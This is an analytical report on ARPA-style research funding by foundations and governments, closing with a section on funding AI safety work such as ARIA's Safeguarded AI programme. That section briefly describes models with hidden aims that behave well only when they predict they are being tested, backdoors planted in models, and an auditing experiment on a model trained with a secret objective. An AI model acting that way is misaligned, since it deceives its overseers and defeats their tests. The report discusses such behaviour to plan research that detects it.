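A private foundation can fund a breakthrough without worrying about which country will manufacture the resulting product. In 2020 the Wellcome Trust, a health charity in London, put up $300 million to start Wellcome Leap, an American nonprofit whose programs span about 30 countries. Because the money is private, the British government doesn't have to justify to taxpayers why some of it goes to California.

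Private funders are also not subject to procurement law or annual budget votes. They can pick a laboratory without advertising for proposals, and no new president can dismiss their director. Under American tax law, a foundation that pays a company must still check that the money serves a charitable purpose, but this is much less work than following federal contracting rules.

Most private funders have far less money than DARPA, rely on a few donors, and can't buy what their programs produce. Leap, one of the bigger ones, gave out $146 million in 2025, according to Grantable, a website that collects tax filings. That is about a thirtieth of DARPA's budget.

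### Dugan and Gabriel's case

Regina Dugan and Kaigham Gabriel ran DARPA under President Obama and then started Wellcome Leap, where Dugan is chief executive. In *Changing the Business of Breakthroughs*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, they argue that governments find it difficult to act globally and that companies can't pay for health research with no clear financial return. They say a foundation can act globally and fund such research, without waiting for an election or a shift in political opinion.

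Their main example is the mRNA vaccine. In 2010 Dan Wattendorf, a DARPA program manager, proposed injecting people with mRNA so their bodies would make antibodies. Many scientists objected that there was no evidence it would work, and Wattendorf replied that there was no evidence it wouldn't. DARPA funded the program when Moderna had only a handful of employees.

Moderna's vaccine is a good argument for program managers but a poor one for philanthropy, because a government agency took the risk. In 2020 the American government also promised to buy hundreds of millions of doses. Dugan and Gabriel give little credit to the National Institutes of Health, which had funded earlier research on modified mRNA and helped design the vaccine.

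*A New Model for Philanthropy?*, in Issues in Science and Technology, contains two friendly replies. In one, an MIT lecturer who co-wrote a book on DARPA agreed that governments have trouble with failure but worried about scale, since DARPA was then spending $3.8 billion a year. The lecturer thought that ARPA-E had shown a tenth of that was enough for important progress, and that foundations could pool their money. Several technology billionaires had already done so through Fast Grants, which paid for coronavirus research. But a tenth of DARPA's budget is still more than twice what Leap gave out in 2025.

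The other reply came from a former executive at Xerox PARC, Sun Microsystems and Google, who asked what would replace Pentagon procurement. One suggestion was an advance market commitment, like the one for COVID-19 vaccines. Foundations can contribute to such commitments but rarely have enough money to make one alone. In 2009 the Gates Foundation contributed $50 million to a $1.5 billion commitment for pneumococcal vaccines, and governments supplied the rest.

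Neither reply addresses who would hold a philanthropic ARPA to account. Congress could order an evaluation of ARPA-E, and members of the House of Lords could question ARIA's chief executive about its American partners. Leap has to file a public tax return but otherwise answers to its board and donors. This independence frees a foundation from both political interference and outside scrutiny, so it would have to invite that scrutiny itself.

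### Wellcome Leap

Wellcome Leap's program directors have much the same authority as DARPA's program managers. Each one sets a measurable goal, chooses the teams and runs the program, typically for three years. Wellcome Leap warns recruits, "don't plan to come for a career." Several programs have had budgets of $50 million. The teams stay at their own universities and companies. The director can rewrite their milestones, drop teams and add new ones, which is why Wellcome Leap pays them through contracts instead of grants.

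Leap's director judges each proposal by what it would add to the program's goal, rather than ranking proposals by peer review. Dugan and Gabriel say this has brought in more young researchers, because applicants don't need to prove an idea before trying it. They give no figures, but their claim fits the experimental evidence that reviewers mark down novel proposals.

Leap's clearest advantage is speed. It asks universities and companies to sign a standard funding agreement before they apply, so a chosen team can start within days or weeks. Twenty-one organizations signed in the first year, and more than 160 had signed by September 2025. Applicants get 30 days to write a short abstract, wait two weeks for feedback, and then get another 30 days to write a full proposal. Leap decides 30 days later. The process takes about 100 days, and Dugan and Gabriel say other funders can take more than a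 year.

Leap also commits to only one year of work at first, and funds the second and third years if the idea looks promising. This limits the money lost on a bad choice, so directors can spend less time on selection. The arrangement is harder on a university, which has to employ people for a project that may stop after twelve months. A government agency with other transaction authority could probably copy both practices.

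Leap's quantum computing program produced a result that had some value but fell short of a breakthrough. The $50 million program started in 2023 and tested whether quantum computers could solve problems in biology that ordinary computers can't. It set aside $40 million for research and up to $10 million for prizes. A team could win $5 million by beating the best conventional methods. It could win $2 million by running its application on a machine with more than 50 qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, and showing a clear path to an eventual advantage.

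In April 2026 Leap awarded a single $2 million prize, to a team that simulated a light-activated cancer drug, and announced no winner of the $5 million prize. The program's director said it was now much clearer where quantum computing could help in biology and where it could not. That claim is easier to credit because Leap had fixed the prize criteria in advance and outsiders could see that it did not award most of the prize money. Leap expects to start a follow-on program.

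In Utero, a $50 million program that Leap launched in 2022, aimed to make it possible to halve the rate of stillbirths. Researchers at the University of Cambridge found markers in the mother's blood that could predict several dangerous conditions. Leap reported accuracy above 80 percent as early as 12 weeks into pregnancy. Suppose one of these conditions affects 50 of every 1,000 pregnancies, and the test is right for 80 percent of the women with it and 80 percent of those without. It would correctly warn 40 women and wrongly warn 190, so about one warning in six would be right. The test could still be useful if the next step is a cheap scan, but that result falls far short of halving stillbirths.

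Leap then needed someone to turn the test into a product. In January 2026 it partnered with Medicines360, a nonprofit that develops women's health products, and the two were still looking for money. In October, Wellcome Leap's *UZIMA* (2026) announced a $100 million program with the Gates Foundation to develop tools against stillbirth and try them in several countries, starting in sub-Saharan Africa. Each partner will pay half over three years, and they have said wider use will need more funders. The next stage will therefore cost at least twice as much as In Utero did, although it also covers tools that Gates had supported separately.

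Another handover was faster. Leap paid the biologist Pamela Bjorkman, at the California Institute of Technology, to run monkey tests of a vaccine against many coronaviruses. She estimated that Leap had cut the work from two years to six months. In 2022 CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccines, agreed to pay up to $30 million for the first human trials. Unlike most other fields, health has several organizations like CEPI that can take over a promising prototype.

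### Schools as customers

The Advanced Education Research and Development Fund (AERDF) has to persuade schools to use its products, and about 13,000 school districts in the United States make their own purchases. AERDF began in 2021 with $200 million from the Gates Foundation, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative and the Walton Family Foundation. According to Chalkbeat's *Big education funders Gates, Walton, and Chan Zuckerberg are coming together*, AERDF planned to spend $20 million to $40 million on each program over three to five years.

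An executive director runs each AERDF program. When AERDF advertised for a new director in 2024, its chief executive said the person did not need a PhD or the right connections, edCircuit reported. Under AERDF's *Request for Proposals* (2022), applicants to the reading program announced their interest, wrote a short concept note and, if invited, submitted a full proposal and sat for an interview. This procedure looks closer to an ordinary foundation's than to Leap's 100-day process.

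AERDF's first program, EF+Math, tried to improve math learning by strengthening skills such as memory and planning. Its goal was to double the number of Black and Latino students in grades three to eight who were proficient in math. EF+Math's *Developing New Approaches to Math Equity* reported that the program chose three teams to continue at its midpoint. One of the teams had invented a basketball game that teaches fractions.

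The program's five years ended in the spring of 2026. In edCircuit's *AERDF Announces Outcomes of Five-Year R&D Effort on Math and Executive Functioning*, AERDF lists new products, research papers and a public library of teaching materials. A company had acquired one of the products and was selling it. But the announcement gives no figure for how many more students became proficient, although raising that number was the original goal. National math scores fell during the pandemic, so a good program could easily have missed the target, but AERDF could still have reported the size of any shortfall.

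Its reading program, Reading Reimagined, cost $40 million over five years, according to K-12 Dive. CSBA's *New research offers recommendations on how to boost literacy rates* reported that the program analyzed 85,000 reading assessments and tested new methods with 30,000 students. The program concluded that schools stop teaching basic reading skills too early, and asked states to extend their standards for those skills through grade eight. The customer here is a state government, which could apply the finding in every classroom without buying anything.

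Chalkbeat was initially skeptical because the three donors' earlier education projects had a mixed record. For example, a Gates project on evaluating teachers had not raised test scores. Chalkbeat also disclosed that Gates and Walton support its journalism. Independent criticism is hard to find in this field because a few foundations fund both the programs and some of the reporting on them.

### Speculative Technologies

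Speculative Technologies, the nonprofit that Benjamin Reinhardt runs, works on new materials and ways of manufacturing them. Its programs are for ideas that need too much engineering for a university laboratory and are too uncertain for a startup. The programs include making fibers as strong as spider silk and building electronics from tiny components without a semiconductor factory.

At Speculative Technologies, a program lead first spends nine months designing a program, for $10,000 a month, according to the nonprofit's *Program Lead Job Description*. The lead has to produce a detailed technical plan and a network of people who want to work on it. If the plan is good enough, the lead may run the program for up to five years, which partly solves the timing problem with ARPA-E's three-year contracts. The organization can also drop a weak plan after spending $90,000 on the lead's pay, plus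 some travel costs. *Coordinated Research Programs* (2025), a note from MIT Proto Ventures that draws on Speculative Technologies' guide for research leaders, puts the cost of a full program of this kind at $10 million to $50 million.

Speculative Technologies disagrees with an important part of the ARPA model, working only with outside teams. Its *Spectech Lessons and Updated Hypotheses from 2025* reaffirmed the view that this is "severely limiting" and added that the organization needed a building where researchers could work. DARPA could hire Bolt, Beranek and Newman, but a small nonprofit probably has trouble finding a contractor like that, or getting its full attention. This supports the critics who think DARPA's success depended on companies that no longer exist.

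The nonprofit may have had more influence through teaching than through its own programs. It runs the Brains training program and has arranged mentors for ARIA's programme directors. It is not known whether this makes the directors better at their job.

### Focused research organizations

A focused research organization hires scientists and engineers to work in one place, for a limited time, on a single technical obstacle. A typical team has 20 to 30 people. Adam Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded the nonprofit Convergent Research in 2021 to start such organizations. By 2025 it had launched ten, with money from Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and more than 30 other philanthropists, according to the Tony Blair Institute.

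The idea came out of discussions among MIT researchers who mostly worked on mapping the brain. A map of the brain's wiring would help thousands of scientists, but no single laboratory can afford the engineers needed to make mapping cheap, and a company could not easily charge for the result. E11 Bio, one of Convergent's organizations, is trying to cut the cost of mapping a hundredfold (Marblestone, Gamick et al., 2025).

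The table compares this design with the three funders.

| | Wellcome Leap | AERDF | Speculative Technologies | Focused research organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who leads | Program director | Program's executive director | Program lead | Its own chief executive |
| Length | Usually three years | Three to five years | Nine months of design, then up to five years | Limited, often about five years |
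| Who does the work | Outside teams | Outside teams and school districts | Outside teams, with plans for its own workspace | Its own employees |
| Rival approaches | Several | Several at first | Depends on the program | Usually one |
| Likely users | Patients and health systems | Schools | Manufacturers | Other researchers |

A focused research organization keeps the ARPA model's precise goal, deadline and powerful leader, but it doesn't separate the person who judges the work from the people who do it. A DARPA manager with ten teams can cut the worst three and give their money to the others, while a chief executive with 25 employees can change the plan but can hardly replace the staff with a rival group that has a better idea. Convergent does some of the outside judging, since it chooses the founders and introduces them to donors.

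This suggests using a focused research organization when the obstacle is clear and the work is mostly engineering, and an ARPA program when nobody knows which approach will succeed. Finding users is also less of a problem, because scientists will generally adopt a good free tool or dataset. Marblestone told the Federation of American Scientists that the early organizations had released major datasets. Nobody has shown that university laboratories would have done less with the same money.

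Governments have started to copy the design. Britain's science ministry funded Bind Research, which is not a Convergent organization. In April 2026 ARIA and Convergent Research (2026) launched two more in Britain. Meridial will map connections in living brains, and Echo Labs works on ecology. ARIA is contributing £21 million, according to BriefGlance's *UK Unveils New Frontier for Science with ARIA-Backed Research Hubs* (2026). The US National Science Foundation has asked for advice on a similar scheme called Tech Labs. Donors paid for the first trials of this unfamiliar kind of organization, so governments could look at working examples before spending public money.

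### Five attempts with $50 million

Suppose a foundation puts $50 million into an ARPA-style fund, enough to pay for five programs at $10 million each. If each program has an independent 10 percent chance of a breakthrough, the chance that all five fail is 0.9⁵, or 59 percent, so even a well-run fund would probably produce no breakthrough.

The table gives the fund's main alternatives.

| Choice | Programs | Hit rate | Chance of no breakthrough |
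|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | 5 | 10% | 59% |
| Halve each budget, same hit rate | 10 | 10% | 35% |
| Halve each budget, half the hit rate | 10 | 5% | 60% |
| Choose easier goals | 5 | 30% | 17% |
| Keep $10 million for handover | 4 | 10% | 66% |
| Pool with three similar funds | 20 | 10% | 12% |

Smaller programs help only if halving a program's budget leaves it with more than about half its chance of success. That may be true of software but is unlikely for a new material, where half the budget might pay for the theory but not the test equipment.

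Easier goals improve the odds, but ordinary funders might have supported them anyway. A small fund can do better by choosing problems where a failure would be informative. Leap's quantum program was reasonably likely to be useful whether or not it succeeded, because companies and governments were spending heavily on quantum computers without knowing whether the machines would help biology. A fund should also avoid running five programs that all depend on one assumption. If they succeed or fail together, the chance that all five fail rises from 59 percent to 90 percent.

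The table counts breakthroughs whether or not anyone uses them, so keeping $10 million for handover looks worse there. Giving up one program in five for this reserve is worthwhile if it raises a breakthrough's chance of reaching users by more than a quarter, for example from 40 percent to over 50 percent. Medicines360's search for money suggests that a health fund without a reserve could easily stall at handover.

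A pooled fund of $200 million would be expected to produce two breakthroughs, the same total as four separate funds splitting that money. But if the four stay separate, at least two of them will probably produce none, and their donors may conclude that the model doesn't work. A donor to the pooled fund has an 88 percent chance of sharing in at least one success. The drawback is that one director's taste may shape all 20 programs, so the donors would be wise to pool the money but hire several people to choose the programs.

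At Leap's usual $50 million per program, the whole fund would pay for only one program. Leap had launched 12 programs by September 2025. At the same hit rate, there is a 28 percent chance that none of them produces a breakthrough. For AERDF's four programs, the chance is 66 percent.

### Dependence on a few donors

Donors don't face elections, but they do change their minds, and they can do so without the public vote that Congress has had to take each time it cut or protected ARPA-E. Government Technology reported that AERDF's four programs all drew on the same three foundations. One of these is the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, whose founders, Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, said in November 2025 that they would concentrate their philanthropy on biology research. This doesn't mean that AERDF has lost money it was counting on, but it can't assume that they will contribute to its next round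 of funding.

Leap is in a stronger position. In 2022 the Wellcome Trust added $335 million to its first gift and said it expected to give Leap about 5 percent of its future funding. The trust planned to spend £16 billion over the following decade, so 5 percent would be about £80 million a year. Pivotal, Melinda French Gates's group of organizations, joined Leap in a $100 million partnership in 2025, and the Gates Foundation formed its own partnership with Leap in 2026. Both partnerships are for women's health, where Leap already had three programs. The new money makes Leap less dependent on Wellcome, but it also gives donors a larger say in which problems Leap's directors may look for.

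An organization with rich backers can still fail if it depends on the market to take over its work. Arena BioWorks, a research institute, started in early 2024 with $500 million for basic biology and planned to form companies to develop the resulting drugs. It had no ARPA-style program managers, but it relied on the same kind of donors as the funders that do. It closed less than two years later and blamed weak funding and uncertain policy, according to BioSpace's *Arena BioWorks Folds Less Than Two Years After Launch, Blames ‘Policy Uncertainty’*.

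In 2025, investors put large sums into private companies that use AI for science, such as Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences. These companies can pay for expensive laboratories and for the people who might otherwise run a nonprofit's program, but they need something to sell. After that year's hiring freezes and canceled grants in Washington, Speculative Technologies was surer than before that ambitious research has to rely mainly on private money. It also concluded that a lot of technology work suits neither venture capitalists nor philanthropists, which is hard to reconcile with relying on private money.

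## What the evidence implies for funding AI safety research

AI safety research includes work on getting AI systems to do what people intend, finding out when they don't, and limiting the harm when they fail. Part of the money for it comes from the companies whose products the researchers are checking. Britain's ARIA has been running a £59 million program in this field since mid-2024 and has had to cope with a technology that changes within months.

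### Problems that suit an ARPA

Azoulay and colleagues think the ARPA model suits problems with a measurable goal, a technology at an early stage, and an obstacle on the path to market. AI safety problems differ widely on all three. The ratings below are judgments, because nobody seems to have tested these conditions in AI safety.

| Problem | Measurable goal | Early stage | Obstacle on the path to market |
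|---|---|---|---|
| Proving that software lacks certain flaws | Yes, a computer can check the proof | Yes in 2024, less so now | High cost; few buyers ask for proofs |
| Detecting backdoors planted in a model | Yes, if the testers planted them | Yes | Few buyers |
| Testing a model for dangerous abilities | Partly | No | Small; developers and governments already pay |
| Showing that a model has no hidden aims | No agreed measure | Yes | Buyers can't tell a good method from a bad one |
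| Making a chatbot follow ordinary instructions | Yes | No | None; developers profit from it |

Formal verification of software is the clearest fit for the ARPA model. Engineers write a specification, a precise statement of what a piece of software may do, and then a mathematical proof that the software keeps to it. A small program checks every step of the proof, so engineers can have an AI system write it without trusting that system. A program manager can ask for a verified firewall, and anyone with the proof checker can see whether a team has delivered one. But the proof doesn't protect against routes of attack that the specification leaves out.

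A hidden aim is a goal that a model pursues only when it predicts it won't be caught. If a model misbehaves in one situation out of 10,000, the chance that 1,000 random tests all miss the problem is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. After 30,000 clean tests, a tester could be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in 10,000, but only for situations like the tests. A model with a hidden aim could pass all 30,000 if it can distinguish tests from real use.

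A program manager can't get a roadmap from the AI companies either. In September 2026 a researcher resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that the researcher was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet.

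### Safeguarded AI

The software engineer David Dalrymple, known as davidad, was the first director of ARIA's Safeguarded AI program. He wanted to show that powerful AI could do useful work, such as running power grids, under mathematical guarantees of safety. A "gatekeeper" would let an AI system act only within limits that it could verify. According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the program's revised plan from May 2026, ARIA hoped to build a consensus that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

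The program had three parts. Mathematicians and software developers would build tools for writing specifications and checking proofs. One nonprofit team would get £18 million to develop AI systems that could use the tools. Other teams would look for applications. ARIA funded nine of these teams in 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One of them, led by the startup HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains to find out where such a system would be useful.

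ARIA never chose the team that was to receive £18 million. It had funded up to five groups to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told colleagues he would probably select none of them. The last four or five leading AI models had all been more capable than he expected, and he thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed during a call, as Dalrymple recounts in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

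ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools. In 2026 it also canceled the second stage of the applications work and turned mainly to cybersecurity, though it let the existing application projects finish. On the program's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA explains that rapid progress had disproved one of its hypotheses, that high-risk AI might not become openly available. This is close to what Russell calls intelligible failure, because other funders can see which assumption was wrong.

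The new work builds on HACMS, a DARPA program that Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive, once led. In HACMS, formally verified software on real vehicles, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers. ARIA is now spending £22 million on eight projects to test whether AI can make formal verification practical for widely used software and hardware. The projects' targets range from systems that contain AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

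After almost three years, Dalrymple became an adviser and handed the program over to Nora Ammann, who had worked on it from the start, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). ARIA still listed Ammann as programme director in mid-October 2026, but by November 23 it listed nobody in that role and gave no reason. The program is due to end in December 2027.

Stopping the £18 million award looks like a good use of a manager's discretion. The chosen team would have worked until the end of 2027, and commercial models were already writing useful proofs in 2026. A conventional funder would probably have finished the competition, since it had promised one. But groups that had spent months on their proposals lost the chance to win, and similar experiences made MIT professors wary of depending on DARPA.

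The program has also moved away from ARIA's original aim in 2024, which was to change how companies deploy powerful AI. It now mainly uses AI to make other software secure, and Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. This is still safety research, because secure software limits the damage an attacker or a misbehaving AI system can do. But a program can nearly always look successful if its managers may replace the goal halfway through. A fair evaluation in 2028 would cover the goal ARIA dropped as well as the ones it adopted.

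### TrojAI and the Alignment Project

IARPA found a way to measure part of the problem of hidden behavior. Its TrojAI program, which began in 2019, paid several teams to detect backdoors, which make a model misbehave when a certain pattern appears in its input. The National Institute of Standards and Technology trained sets of models, planted backdoors in some of them, and scored the teams' detectors on models the teams had not seen. Because the testers knew which models had backdoors, IARPA could compare rival methods fairly. The results may not carry over to detecting aims that models acquired by accident in training, since nobody knows for certain which models have them.

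The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies and tests advanced AI, funds this harder kind of work through grants. Its Alignment Project typically gives researchers £50,000 to £1 million, plus computing power and expert support, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. The first round, in February 2026, funded 60 projects in eight countries. The fund then totalled about £27 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

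The Alignment Project's grants average about £450,000 per project, compared with £2.75 million for each of ARIA's eight new ones. With so many small grants, nobody has to decide in advance which approach to hidden aims will work, and a bad choice usually wastes less than £1 million. But a grant fund normally has less power to make teams combine their results or to move money from one team to another. ARIA is among the Alignment Project's backers, so Britain is in effect trying both methods. The results will be difficult to compare because the two programmes mostly fund work on different problems.

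### Possible customers

A safety method does little good until somebody applies it to AI systems that people use. An ARPA for AI safety would have several possible customers, but none has the military's combination of knowledge, test sites and procurement budget.

| Customer | What it can demand | What it can test | What it can pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Tools that fit their own systems | Their own models, including the inner workings | Research, tools and staff |
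| Government institutes | Little, unless a law or agreement gives them access | Models that developers share, and open models | Grants, testing and tools for their own use |
| Insurers | Evidence of safety before they offer coverage | Mostly a customer's security practices | Inspections, if premiums cover the cost |
| European Commission | Information about models, access to them and corrections | General-purpose models | Its own evaluations and outside experts |
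| New York and Illinois regulators | Safety frameworks and incident reports; in Illinois, also audits | Mainly whether developers follow the rules | Enforcement; developers bear most other costs |

AI developers matter most for research on models' hidden aims, because only they can change how they train their models. Dalrymple expected them to want ARIA's verification tools as well, partly because difficult proofs make good training tasks for new models. That would give the tools a ready market, but a publicly funded safety program could then help companies build more capable AI. A funder should decide beforehand whether it accepts that risk.

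Government institutes often depend on AI developers' cooperation. The US AI Safety Institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test models before release. Its first director left in February 2025, and Insurance Journal (2025) reported that her departure left the institute's direction under President Trump uncertain. A program manager who had counted on that institute as the only user of the research would have had no assured user within a year.

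Insurers could charge a company less for coverage against hacking if it uses verified software, because they have enough data on ordinary cyberattacks to estimate the savings. They have no such data on a catastrophe caused by AI, and the loss could exceed their capital. In 2025, some American insurers sought permission to exclude AI from business policies, and an insurer that refuses all AI risks has no use for a better safety test.

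Regulators have the strongest powers. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois will go further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

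The audits required by Illinois law could create steady demand for safety tests. But a three-year program starting in January 2027 would end in December 2029, after two years of audits, so its manager would need to give auditors something usable within the first year. An auditor paid by the developer may also prefer a test that is easy to pass, so a funder who wants strict tests will probably have to work with the regulators on standards too.

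Secure software has more conventional buyers. In October 2026 the British government assigned £70 million to a center for finding software vulnerabilities and £60 million to a National Cyber Shield, according to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026). ARIA also has contacts among companies that run critical infrastructure. It wants them to help write realistic specifications and calls their adoption of verified software the program's "ultimate test of success." These users can do some of what military officers do at DARPA, but ARIA can't require any of them to buy the software.

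### Programs that AI progress overtakes

A plan can quickly go out of date, as the labor required for formal verification shows. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA's May 2026 call for cybersecurity proposals, reports that verifying seL4, the core of a secure operating system, took about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. That is about 340 lines per person-year. The call also describes a test in which ordinary AI models were given only the specifications for 12,504 tasks across three programming languages. They produced verified programs for 82 percent of the tasks in the easiest language and 27 percent in the hardest.

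On October 22, 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that the AI model Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries (Anthropic, *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*, 2026). The proofs are narrower than seL4's; some, for example, rule out memory errors only for inputs up to a set size. Still, ARIA's cybersecurity projects were due to start on September 1, so the cost of their basic method was changing before their first eight-week cycle ended.

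When costs fall this fast, a team can finish sooner by starting later. Suppose nine people would need three years to complete a proof that takes 27 person-years. If the work required halves every year and they wait one year, they need only 13.5 person-years. They finish in two and a half years, including the wait, at half the cost. Not everyone should wait, because somebody has to build the tools that lower the cost, and attackers will not wait. But the falling cost is a good reason not to commit three years of money to one large proof.

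Shorter funding stages help with this problem. Imagine a three-year project that costs £500,000 every six months, with a 20 percent chance in each half-year that outside progress makes the rest pointless. The chance that it is still worth doing at the end is 0.8⁶, or 26 percent. A funder that commits everything at the start spends £3 million. A funder that stops paying as soon as the project becomes pointless spends £1.8 million on average and can use the rest for something else.

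ARIA's cybersecurity projects have even shorter stages. A team spends six weeks building and verifying a piece of software. An independent "red team" then spends a week trying to break it. In the last week, the original team studies the results and agrees on a new target with ARIA. A 15-month project can go through eight of these cycles. ARIA also kept its call for applications open and reviews new ones in quarterly batches, so it can add a team if a new approach appears.

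Eight weeks suits software that a team can build in pieces, but would be much too short for a new mathematical theory. ARIA generally reviews each project every quarter. In *Oral evidence* (2025) to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, Ilan Gur said that parts of a program's plan would probably be out of date after three to five years, and that the director of ARIA's AI hardware program had moved to close two projects within six months. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists at least seven of Safeguarded AI's mathematical projects as closed, but does not show whether any ended early.

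Faster AI progress can also make research on hidden aims outdated. A detection method that works on today's models may fail on the next generation without anyone noticing. One of the open questions Ammann lists for the program is whether alignment methods will keep working as AI becomes more capable. A manager could address this by requiring teams to repeat their main test on each important new model.

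### Pay and access to models

ARIA pays well by government standards. Gur's package for 2024–25 was £455,000, more than two and a half times the prime minister's salary, according to Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive*. AI companies can pay much more. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers more than $100 million over several years.

ARIA's project budgets allow good salaries because the teams are small. The agency suggested teams of two to four people, £2.5 million to £3.5 million per project, and up to £200,000 of computing per cycle. A £3 million project with eight cycles might spend £1.6 million on computing. The other £1.4 million would cover three people for 15 months at about £370,000 a year each, including overheads. That should attract strong engineers, though not the researchers AI companies want most. An agency can also recruit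 managers from outside AI companies. Dalrymple had been an engineer at Twitter and helped invent a cryptocurrency, and Ammann had founded a research organization.

Access to models is harder to buy. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to have a secret aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the one that failed could only send the model messages, without access to its inner workings or training data. Four teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that an outside funder could hire excellent researchers and still learn little without a developer's help.

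Anyone can download and examine open-weight models, so researchers can study them without permission. The AI Security Institute found that recent open models matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For many safety questions, that delay is a reasonable trade for independence, but it is less acceptable when the concern is a new ability that only the latest closed models have.

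Money from developers creates a further dependence. OpenAI supplied £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic also funds it. EconoTimes reported that the two companies have also agreed to give a new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in resources. Companies that profit from AI ought to help pay for its safety, but a researcher who hopes for another grant may hesitate to publish a result that embarrasses a funder. The risk is smaller if a public body chooses the projects and the companies can't withdraw their support over a finding.

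### The resignation of ARIA's chair

Matt Clifford had chaired ARIA since 2022 and had written the British government's plan for using AI to help the economy. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, responsible for its dealings with governments outside North America. He said he would remain ARIA's chair, but within days he announced he was stepping down.

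The government had approved the arrangement in advance. Officials learned of the job on July 31, and in August they agreed on safeguards with the interim permanent secretary, the top civil servant in ARIA's parent department, according to a letter to Parliament from the science minister, McDonald (2026). Clifford would stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and not use ARIA information to help the company. Anthropic announced the appointment on September 2.

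Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, called Matt Clifford's roles at Aria and Anthropic a "clear conflict of interest" (Jones 2026, *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role*). Other critics objected to the Anthropic job itself. Darling (2026), in *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK's Sovereign AI*, complained that British startups would now compete against a well-connected lobbyist who was supposed to be their champion.

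Clifford said he chose to leave so that the new job would not become "a distraction from ARIA's incredible work," and noted that he had just finished his first full term. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior members of Parliament had forced him out. Stan (2026) observed in *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* that the facts fit both accounts. Onwurah welcomed the decision but still wanted to know how the government had assessed the conflict.

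The government asked Clifford to stay until November 6 while it looked for a successor, and he agreed. During that time, ARIA had to report to the department every two weeks on any use of the safeguards and could not agree to any partnership with Anthropic. McDonald expressed confidence in these rules but asked officials to consider stronger procedures for conflicts of interest.

Onwurah said that Clifford's roles conflicted, but she did not accuse him of steering money to Anthropic. ARIA's programme directors choose the projects, so a chair has limited influence over individual awards. The conflict was still serious for an agency that funds AI safety. ARIA's teams buy computing and use commercial AI models, and Anthropic is both a possible supplier and a possible user of their results. A chair can withdraw from single decisions, but can't easily avoid influencing the agency's general direction.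 The ban on partnerships was sensible, but it prevented ARIA from making new agreements with Anthropic for two months, when the company's cooperation could be useful.

### Design choices for a safety funder

Some of the evidence below comes from other fields. The last column separates inferences about AI safety from observations.

| Choice | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Give program managers the problems with checkable results, and fund work on hidden aims mainly through many smaller grants | ARPA-E's cost target gave battery researchers a clear goal; hidden aims have no agreed measure | Inference |
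| Review targets every two or three months, and leave part of the budget uncommitted | ARIA could redirect £18 million because it had not yet awarded the money | One observed case; the benefit is an inference |
| Look for a user before launching a program | In GAO's ten DARPA cases, existing demand was among the most important factors | Observed in defense; inference for AI |
| Pay an independent team to attack the results | HACMS, IARPA and ARIA all use outside testers | Observed practice; its effect on success is an inference |
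| Agree on model access before choosing teams | The team without full access failed to find the secret aim in Anthropic's experiment | Inference from four teams |
| Bar an agency's leaders from jobs at AI companies while they serve | Safeguards that the government had approved did not keep Parliament's confidence in Clifford's dual role | Inference from one case |
| Keep the original goal on record when a program changes direction | Safeguarded AI replaced most of its first aim within two years | Inference |

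Frequent reviews can make hiring harder, because an engineer may not leave a secure job for a project that ARIA could end at the next review. The funder could reduce this risk by promising three months' staff costs whenever it stops a project for reasons unrelated to the team's work. For the three-person team in the example above, that would cost about £280,000, or 9 percent of a £3 million budget. This would be much cheaper than running an obsolete project for another year, and managers might find it easier to stop a project if the team had time to look for other work.
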